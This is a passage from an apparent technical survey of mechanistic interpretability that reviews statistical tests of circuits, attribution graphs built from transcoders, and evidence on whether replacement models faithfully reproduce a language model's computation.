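Even a known circuit can be hard to translate into another form. InterpBench describes its circuits as components, but Geng and colleagues needed lists of connections. For one task, the benchmark's diagram gave 30 connections, while reproducing what the components did took 587. A search method could score very differently depending on which list it was compared with.

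MIB can show which method performs best under agreed conditions, but not whether a particular circuit is correct. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB. But on their own copying task, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. Anyone relying on a method's benchmark results should still test it on the task they are studying.

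### Statistical tests of a circuit

A faithfulness score is easier to judge if researchers decide in advance what result would count against the circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
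- **Independence:** after researchers ablate the circuit, the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much irrelevant connections matter, researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove connections from those.

Two circuits compiled with Tracr behaved as expected on these tests. Of four circuits from trained models, the one that continues repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, the Docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three. The researchers could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

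An easier test compares a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model, so they had clearly captured something important. A circuit that fails the strict tests is imperfect but may still be informative.

The damage done by removing a circuit turned out to be a poor measure of its quality. When Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues ablated components by replacing their activations with those from a prompt with different key words, ablating the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This may be because the model responds consistently to the other prompt when everything is replaced, but mixes two incompatible responses when only the circuit is replaced. The pattern did not appear with zero ablation.

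Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a circuit passes whenever the test doesn't detect a problem. Suppose a circuit outperforms the model on 75% of prompts, and the equivalence test accepts anything from 40% to 60%. With only ten prompts, the test rejects the circuit at the usual 5% significance level only if it wins on at least nine prompts or at most one. This circuit would therefore pass about three-quarters of the time. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss problems like this, so a report of a pass should include the number of prompts and an estimate of the test's sensitivity.

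### Testing the explanation along every path

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests claims about what a circuit's parts represent as well as which parts it contains. Researchers replace activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name, their outputs from a sentence with different names but the repetition in the same place should work equally well. If the model's answer changes, the explanation has left something out.

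A full test treats every path through the model separately, so a component can receive one replacement along one path and a different replacement along another. This prevents information from reaching the output by a route the explanation leaves out. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each block of GPT-2 small, a path has 13 options at the attention layer (any of 12 heads, or skipping them) and 2 at the MLP layer (going through or skipping it). That makes 26 options per block and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths through the 12 blocks. Miller and colleagues say the method is often impractical for this reason, and they left it out of their experiments.

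### Looking for the worst case

Researchers can search for prompts on which a circuit fails instead of averaging over prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for published circuits, and Bayat Makou and colleagues report finding ordinary inputs on which the IOI circuit fails systematically. An average over typical sentences could easily miss these failures.

Researchers can also vary how much they ablate each part of a model. A commenter on *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that ablating many parts of a large model at once can produce almost any result, because a search can select parts that matter to the computation but whose effects cancel out. The commenter recommends ablating the parts by random amounts instead of removing them all completely.

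Suppose a model has two components outside a circuit, and one adds 2 to the model's score while the other subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so neither seems to matter. If researchers remove a random fraction of each, the score will typically change by about 0.8. If they choose the most damaging combination, they will remove only the helpful component, and the score will fall by 2.

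A circuit that survives the most damaging ablation has passed a much stronger test than one that survives a fixed replacement. But searching for that ablation takes more computation, and failing to find a damaging combination of values does not prove that none exists. The search may also choose activations that could never occur together in the working model. Researchers therefore have to limit the allowed values, and a circuit's result will depend on those limits.

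### Proving a limit on the error

A proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. Gross and colleagues (2024) proposed using mechanistic explanations to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. An accurate explanation should allow a short proof of a bound close to the model's true accuracy.

A model that names the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them would establish its exact accuracy but would not explain how it works. A shorter proof might show that the model always attends more to larger numbers by at least some minimum amount, and that this amount outweighs every other influence on the answer. Writing such a proof requires understanding the mechanism well enough to avoid checking each case.

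If the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume that the missing part lowers the model's accuracy as much as possible. The bound is still true, but it may be far below the real accuracy. Understanding more of the model reduces the need for such assumptions and tightens the bound, so the gap between the bound and the real accuracy measures how much the explanation is missing.

The method is difficult to apply to large models because the allowances add up. A network may contain many small effects with no obvious pattern. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof cannot rely on this without showing why they cancel. For a language model, researchers would also need to define the inputs and a correct answer precisely, which is much harder for ordinary text than for a list of four numbers.

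## Tracing one answer through a replacement model and counting the unexplained paths

Most of the circuits described so far consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers. When researchers trace circuits through latents instead, they need a way to record what passes through the reconstruction error.

### Giving the error its own nodes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, solved this by treating the reconstruction error as another component of the model. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and wrote each activation as

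activation = contributions of the active latents + error

The sum equals the original activation, so the model runs exactly as before. But researchers can ablate a single latent, or the whole error at one point in the model, and see what changes. An error node is an error that is part of a circuit.

The team studied how the model matches a verb to its subject. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does", not "do". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half of it.

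The errors accounted for only 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Yet removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how well even the largest circuits could perform. Removing those of the attention and MLP layers did less damage. The latents were essential too, because ablating a few nodes from the circuit destroyed the model's performance even with every error node in place.

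Counting nodes can give a false impression of how much a circuit explains, because a single error node can carry any number of features at once. An error node is a whole vector with no label, while a latent adds one direction, which researchers can try to label.

### From transcoder to attribution graph

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model, but not how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Each of its latents reads one direction before the layer and writes another after it, so the latent represents a step in the computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) built circuits from these latents and suggested adding error nodes, as Marks and colleagues had done.

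Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version that most later work follows. The team, at Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from one layer but can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the values of the latents that read at the first three layers, the predicted output of the third MLP layer is

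ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Each matrix D contains the directions that one layer's latents write to the third layer's output. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and real outputs, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million, with 235 active.

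The researchers then built a replacement model by swapping every MLP layer for the transcoder's predictions. For the 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test left out tokens the original got wrong and easy tokens, which the original predicted with at least 80% confidence. Errors also build up across layers, because each layer's latents receive an input that earlier errors have changed.

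To study a particular prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and, at every token position, record the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They add these differences back as fixed error terms. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run.

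The local replacement model's output now matches the original's exactly, but only because the researchers added error terms to make it match. Suppose an MLP layer outputs 10. If the transcoder predicts 9, the error term is 1, and if it predicts 0, the error term is 10.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds for only one prompt, because the error terms are specific to that prompt. If the layer outputs 4 on another prompt and the transcoder predicts 2, adding the saved error of 1 gives 3 instead of 4.

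Freezing attention and normalisation makes the effects of latents on one another linear. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold that each latent applies to its own input. For a source latent s and a target latent t,

effect of s on t = value of s × virtual weight from s to t

The virtual weight covers every route from s to t that does not pass through another latent, including routes through attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" latent has a value of 2 and its virtual weight to a "say Austin" latent is 0.6. The "Texas" latent then contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the "say Austin" latent's input. If the only other contributions are 0.5 from a token and 0.3 from an error node, the total input is 2.0.

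Calculating these effects for every active latent produces an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens, and its edges are the effects. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher cannot trace a path back past one.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the smaller graph. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. Researchers then label the remaining latents and group those that play similar roles.

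The companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas promote latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to promote "say Austin". A direct path also leads from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the local replacement model, researchers need separate experiments to find out whether Haiku takes the same steps.

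### Two scores for the unexplained part

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. They divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges entering the same node, which turns every edge into a share. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Every path traced back from the output ends at either an input token or an error node.

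- The **replacement score** is the share of this influence that comes from paths running from an input token to the output without starting at an error node.
- The **graph completeness score** is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over the nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and that latent gets 70% of its input from tokens and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the latent a weight of 0.80, so it is (1 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.70)/1.80 = 0.76.

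The completeness score gives partial credit for a path that researchers can trace only partway back, while the replacement score gives none. Neither score measures how complete a circuit is, which needs a separate test.

The table gives the scores for a representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Each type of transcoder had 10 million latents in total.

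| Transcoder | Graph completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, but the replacement scores differ widely. Path length probably explains most of the difference in replacement scores. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

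A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much path length could matter. If each step has an 80% chance of avoiding an error node, a path of 2.3 steps avoids them all with a probability of 0.80^2.3, or about 0.60. For the per-layer transcoders, a 78% chance per step over 3.7 steps gives 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40. Both results are close to the reported replacement scores. With paths of 2.3 steps, the per-layer transcoders would reach about 0.56. This is only an illustration, because the path lengths come from a different prompt and the share of error varies from node to node.

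Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths partly by merging repeated steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen latents activated more Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer graph replaced the chain with latents in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read and leaves fewer places for an error to break the path. But if the original model does work through those steps, the cross-layer graph omits them and still scores higher.

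Later transcoders have scored higher on other models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because the models and prompts differ. Studies also differ in how many latents they include before pruning. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) includes the 4,096 most influential, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* includes 7,500.

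### What pruning costs

Pruning makes a graph readable by removing parts that the transcoder did capture. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model completes with "SG". The pruning threshold is roughly the share of influence on the output that the remaining nodes carry.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Graph completeness score |
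|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

These scores count pruned nodes as errors. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from several organisations that reproduced circuit tracing on open models, add each pruned latent's output to the error node at the same layer and position. An error node in their pruned graphs can therefore combine computation that the transcoder failed to capture with computation that the researchers pruned. Comparing the scores before and after pruning shows how much of the gap comes from each.

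The diagrams in published case studies usually contain even less than the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues do not score these diagrams because they leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as latents that indicate a prompt is about mathematics. A score for the full graph is therefore weak evidence of how much the diagram explains.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measured this loss for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B. A published, hand-annotated graph kept 21 latents in five groups and scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement. Birardi and Paulo's automated method kept 458 latents in eight groups and scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement.

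The smaller graph was still useful for controlling the model. In prompts about the other 49 states, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the latents for each state's city, state or capital and amplified those for Dallas, Texas or Austin. They tried several combinations of latents for each state and counted a success if any of them changed the answer to "Austin". The automated groups succeeded for 40 states and the human ones for 38, while random sets of latents never did. A few well-chosen latents can therefore redirect an answer even when most of the influence on it comes from elsewhere.

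### Failures with and without error nodes

Some failures are obvious from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Latents related to refusal were active just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They suggest the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its usual training data.

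In other cases, the graph can look complete but leave out the important step. For example, one prompt begins "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally" and breaks off after "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues it with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the output, so it shows where the name came from. But because the researchers froze the attention weights, it doesn't show why the model attended to that word rather than another.

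The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. According to the graph, it answered "B" because of latents that were active on option B, but the graph doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right.

Neither score penalises a graph for this omission. Both treat the frozen attention weights as given, so a path from "Sally" to "Sally" counts as fully explained if it avoids error nodes. When the replacement score is high, researchers can follow the information through the graph but may not know why the model moved it.

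Attribution graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are active by default. When a prompt mentions a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, other latents suppress the "can't answer" latents and the model answers. The graph for that answer does not show the suppressed latents, although the model might have declined to answer if they had stayed active.

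The researchers found these latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Researchers can add an inactive latent to a graph if they already suspect it matters, but searching for one without a hypothesis is much harder because nearly all of the transcoder's millions of latents are inactive on any given prompt.

The scores also cannot detect a wrong label, since they count a latent as explained whatever people call it. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds 36 and 59, they at first thought one latent represented any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They found the mistake by plotting the latent's activity on all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, but most concepts have no complete list of inputs to check.

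Even a correct label can make a latent seem more general than it is. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A true "say during" latent would be active on all of them, but each latent the team found was active on only some. A graph for one prompt may therefore not apply to another with the same answer.

### Explaining where the model looks

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. An attention head calculates a score for each pair of positions from two activations, one at the position that is looking (the query) and one at the position it might look at (the key). If q and k are these activations and W is a matrix belonging to the head, then

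score = qᵀWk

Both activations are approximately sums of latents, so the researchers can multiply out the product. If latent i has value aᵢ and direction uᵢ at the query, and latent j has value bⱼ and direction vⱼ at the key, the pair contributes

aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ)

The score is the sum of the contributions from all pairs, plus terms for the biases and reconstruction errors. The largest contributions suggest what the head attends to.

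The researchers also need to know which attention heads carry each edge in the graph. With transcoders, an edge can skip many layers, and the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers skipped. Kamath and colleagues therefore used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But effects through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the exact prompt.

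For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the main heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the latents for "name of an aunt or uncle" from these heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many.

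On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to latents for "correct answer" on the option containing 1945. Moving these latents to another option changed the model's choice. Kamath and colleagues then tried to find out how the model had decided that 1945 was correct. The graph pointed to latents for the end of the Second World War, but they could not trace the mechanism further because error nodes hid the inputs coming from the question.

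The method explains attention scores but doesn't fully explain how the model turns them into attention weights. A head's weights at one position always add to 1, so the head may attend to option B because B's score is high or because the scores of A and C are low. Researchers can calculate the contributions for every option, but they still have to search by hand for those that kept the head from attending to other options. The analysis of "Aunt Sally" also left out word order, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts.

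The number of pairs is also a difficulty. If 200 latents are active at each of two positions, there are 40,000 pairs to check for a single head, and several heads may contribute to the same effect. Attention tracing is no longer confined to Anthropic. Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for exploring models' latents, now offers a tool that includes attention in its graphs.

### Why the figures don't add up to one percentage

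Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku, though they say this is hard to quantify. The estimate is based on their own judgement of prompts they chose themselves, and it applies to the original method, which predates the work on attention. They add that even their successful case studies describe only a small part of the mechanism.

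The researchers who reproduced the method on open models had similar difficulties. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that they often could not trace the important circuits because error nodes were so common.

Failing to find a mechanism does not show that the model lacks it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before it starts writing the line, but found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder has no latents for some of the planned words.

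It may be tempting to combine these results into one figure for how much of a model researchers understand. Multiplying the replacement score of 0.61 by one quarter gives about 15%, for example. But this is not 15% of anything, because the two numbers measure different things:

| Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| Explained variance | The variation in activations over many texts |
| Replacement score | The influence along paths in one graph |
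| About a quarter | The prompts that one team tried |

The 0.61 also comes from the 18-layer model, while the one-quarter estimate comes from Haiku. Even within a single model, a prompt with a high replacement score could be among the failures if the important computation happened in attention. A graph with a low score can still identify latents that control the answer.

One measure can also improve while another gets worse. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to make the replacement model's output more like the original's, which reduced the KL divergence between the two outputs from 0.33 to 0.20. The unexplained variance hardly changed, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tested SAEs on 300 conversations. The SAE with the best completeness and replacement scores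 had a slightly larger reconstruction error than one of the others.

The replacement score ignores whether each effect is positive or negative, so it can't be read as a share of the answer. Suppose some latents add 5 to the output's logit, others subtract 5, and an error node adds 1. The latents cancel out, so the net effect comes entirely from the error node. But the latents account for 10 of the 11 units of influence, so the replacement score is 91% if all their inputs trace back to tokens.

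## Checking whether the replacement model reaches the answer in the same way

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an attribution graph explains the original model only if the replacement model is faithful to it. A replacement is mechanistically faithful if it computes its output by the same steps as the original. Error nodes cannot reveal that the steps differ, because they record only where the transcoder's predictions are wrong.

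A replacement model can produce the same outputs as the original through different steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms that produce the same ordered list in different ways. Researchers still sometimes rely on outputs alone. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports that one replacement model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, and concludes that poor decomposition could not explain why a circuit was missing. But the circuit could be missing because the replacement produces the same tokens in a different way.

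### Why transcoders carry more risk than SAEs

Olah argues that an SAE validly describes an activation's contents if its latents each have one meaning and together rebuild the activation, even if the model's computation is hard to follow in those terms. A transcoder is also meant to describe the computation. That description can be false even when every latent has a clear meaning and the prediction error is low, and the transcoder may then behave differently from the model on unfamiliar inputs.

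The transcoder has to match the model's real activations after every layer, which limits how differently it can compute the answer. Similarly, a sorting algorithm that had to match another's memory after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm.

Transcoders can also recover a layer's true directions better than SAEs. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model in which each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and only 8 can be active at once. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, with the same number of latents and the same limit on activity. On average, the vector a neuron writes had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the closest transcoder latent's vector and 0.47 with the closest SAE latent's vector.

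The transcoder had enough latents to copy the layer exactly, and its normalised error was only 0.01. But the similarity was only 0.71, so nearly perfect predictions can come from parts that differ noticeably from the layer's own.

### A latent for something the network never memorised

Olah demonstrated the problem with a layer that outputs the absolute value of each number in its input. Two neurons per number are enough:

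|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on this layer learned almost exactly these neurons when most inputs were zero and the rest were random. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra latent that responds to this input and outputs the whole answer at once. The real layer has no such unit and processes the repeated input like any other.

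The sparsity penalty is lower for the memorising solution because it needs only one active latent on the repeated input, while the faithful solution needs three. The ordinary latents for those three numbers also shifted so that they stayed inactive on the repeated input.

The problem appears in a simplified version with three non-negative inputs, where the real layer passes each input through unchanged. Suppose the transcoder has a memorising latent, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which writes to all three outputs. Suppose it also has an ordinary latent for each input that subtracts the other two, such as ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) for x₁.

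| Input | Real layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

This transcoder has no error if the training data contains only single nonzero numbers and the repeated input. It fails when two nonzero numbers appear together.

In Olah's experiments, memorising latents depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty, so neither was enough alone. Language models probably memorise some text, and a latent for memorised text would be accurate, but it is hard to tell whether the model memorised the text or only the transcoder did.

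### Comparing responses to small changes

The third row of the table suggests a test. At (1, 1, 1) the two outputs are identical, but lowering the first number changes one output of the real layer and all three of the transcoder's. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. At this point the Jacobians are

real layer: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

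transcoder: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

with one bracket for each output. Olah added a penalty to the transcoder's training equal to the squared difference between the two Jacobians, which is 6 here. Calculating full Jacobians would be very expensive in a large model, so the method multiplies both by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average up to a constant.

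Jacobian matching removed the memorising latent, although the ordinary latents for the repeated input remained slightly distorted. A transcoder can also largely avoid a penalty on total activity by using a latent with very large weights and a very negative bias. Such a latent is barely active but can change the Jacobian a lot. A penalty closer to counting active latents reduces this advantage.

A perfect match may not be desirable if the model uses superposition. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other features. When the feature is active, all ten neurons are on, so the layer responds strongly to changes in that feature and weakly to changes in nine other directions. Olah considers those weak responses a by-product of sharing neurons. A transcoder that reproduced them would misrepresent interference as part of the mechanism.

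Transcoders for real models are far from a perfect match for the layers they replace. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobian of an MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B and that of its transcoder. Nearly all of this similarity came from latents that closely matched one of the model's own neurons. The remaining latents alone scored only about 0.05. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons matched the real Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did.

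The highest possible score may be well below 1, so a score of 0.3 does not mean "30% faithful". Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, note that a transcoder can respond in no more independent directions than it has active latents. If a layer responded equally strongly in 2,560 directions, the highest possible score with 50 active latents would be √(50/2,560), or about 0.14. Real layers respond more strongly in some directions than others, which raises the ceiling, but nobody knows how much of the remaining shortfall is interference. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues also found that the match got worse as transcoders grew, which is more worrying because larger transcoders usually have smaller reconstruction errors.

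### A two-step calculation that becomes one step

Cross-layer transcoders have an additional way to go wrong, since a latent can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates this on a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network has four inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

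XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP layer has four neurons and the second has one:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e and g are both 1, so i is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and i is 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any latents in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated for one of the combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. A transcoder trained separately on each layer was just as accurate, but its second-layer latents read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

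Because the cross-layer version has no reconstruction error, its graph would get perfect completeness and replacement scores, but it would still wrongly predict the effect of erasing e. In the real network from the example above, erasing e reduces i to ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The cross-layer graph shows i coming straight from the inputs, so it predicts that i would stay at 1.

Training penalizes the shortcut lightly. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty depends on a latent's value multiplied by the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the joined length is √N. If the penalty were proportional to this product, one latent writing to nine layers would add 3 units, while nine separate latents with the same value would add 9. The actual penalty levels off at high values, so the extra vectors add even less. A TopK transcoder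 limits only the number of active latents, so the extra vectors add no penalty.

### Signs of the same shortcut in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

The evidence from language models is indirect. The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the number was similar across layers in the per-layer version.

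They also traced a set of prompts through published transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the direct contribution to the top answer came from latents in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the direct contribution built up steadily through the model's layers. Different teams trained the two sets of transcoders, so other differences in training may partly explain this result.

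Different types of transcoder can give very different explanations of the same answer. In the MIT software licence, the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" are followed by "sell". The graph from per-layer transcoders contained latents for words about selling and for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that general knowledge of grammar contributes to the answer. The graph from cross-layer transcoders connected "sell" mostly to early latents for individual tokens, which looks like pure memorisation.

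When the researchers suppressed the present-tense latents, the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell". A similar change occurred on a licence they had invented, which the model could not have memorised. This is good evidence that the model can use the grammatical information. The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the cross-layer graph, but they acknowledge that the per-layer transcoder could have added intermediate structure that isn't in the model, and that the cross-layer account could be correct.

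Other results suggest the same thing but don't settle the question. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also found Denmark latents that reinforced the Copenhagen ones, an interaction the cross-layer graph did not show. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two cross-layer transcoders and found that the latents writing most to later layers matched the model's own neurons least. They describe this result as preliminary.

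### Objections to the Boolean example

When the researchers posted their work online, one reader asked for inputs on which the cross-layer replacement and the original give different answers, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. The reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers liked the proposed test but thought faithfulness required more than matching answers. For example, two programs could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and comparing their answers would not reveal the difference.

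Much of this disagreement disappears for someone who plans to edit the model. The two accounts agree on all 16 inputs, but erasing e gives different results in each, so the faithful account makes better predictions by that person's own standard.

Another reader noted that a single layer can compute the Boolean expression, and suggested that the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers replied that they wanted to learn how the original model solved the task, and that their argument is exactly that the penalty encourages transcoders to miss features in the middle layers.

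The researchers thought the most promising fix was to penalize each decoder vector separately, because writing to nine layers would then add about nine units of penalty. In a third comment, a reader who had tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active latents were spread across layers. The report was informal, but it suggests that the low penalty for writing to many layers may not be the whole cause.

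### Disturbing the original and the replacement together

Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness by making the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then comparing how later activations shifted. They froze attention in both models. One layer after the change, the shifts in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

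These figures are consistent with each other. If the real movement has length 1, a prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a squared error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Most of the error one layer later could therefore come from predicting the wrong direction, even if the predicted length was about right.

The errors compound over further layers. The predicted direction gets gradually worse, while the predicted size can become very inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalisation factors causes much of the problem with size. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities, and the errors grew slightly faster in the largest ones, so this test does not show that cross-layer transcoders are less faithful overall.

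The team also ablated each latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later latents. The rank correlation between a graph's estimate of influence and the measured effect averaged 0.72, so the graphs predict fairly well which effects will be large. But a rank correlation doesn't reflect the exact size of the effects, and this one also didn't reflect whether each effect was positive or negative.

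Some successful interventions are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a graph shows latent A exciting B, which excites C. With attention frozen, A's direct effect on B follows almost automatically from the directions A writes and B reads, so suppressing A is nearly certain to lower B. The effects on C and on the answer are the informative results. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several layers and used the one where the intervention had the largest effect, which makes agreement with the graph more likely.

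Researchers can sometimes compare a graph with a mechanism that others found independently. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, did this for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder contained relevant latents, but one of the most influential promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. It promoted "62" (for 1762) even when the starting year was 1790. Several latents together may produce the correct comparison, but individually they did not match the known neurons.

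### What to check before accepting a traced mechanism

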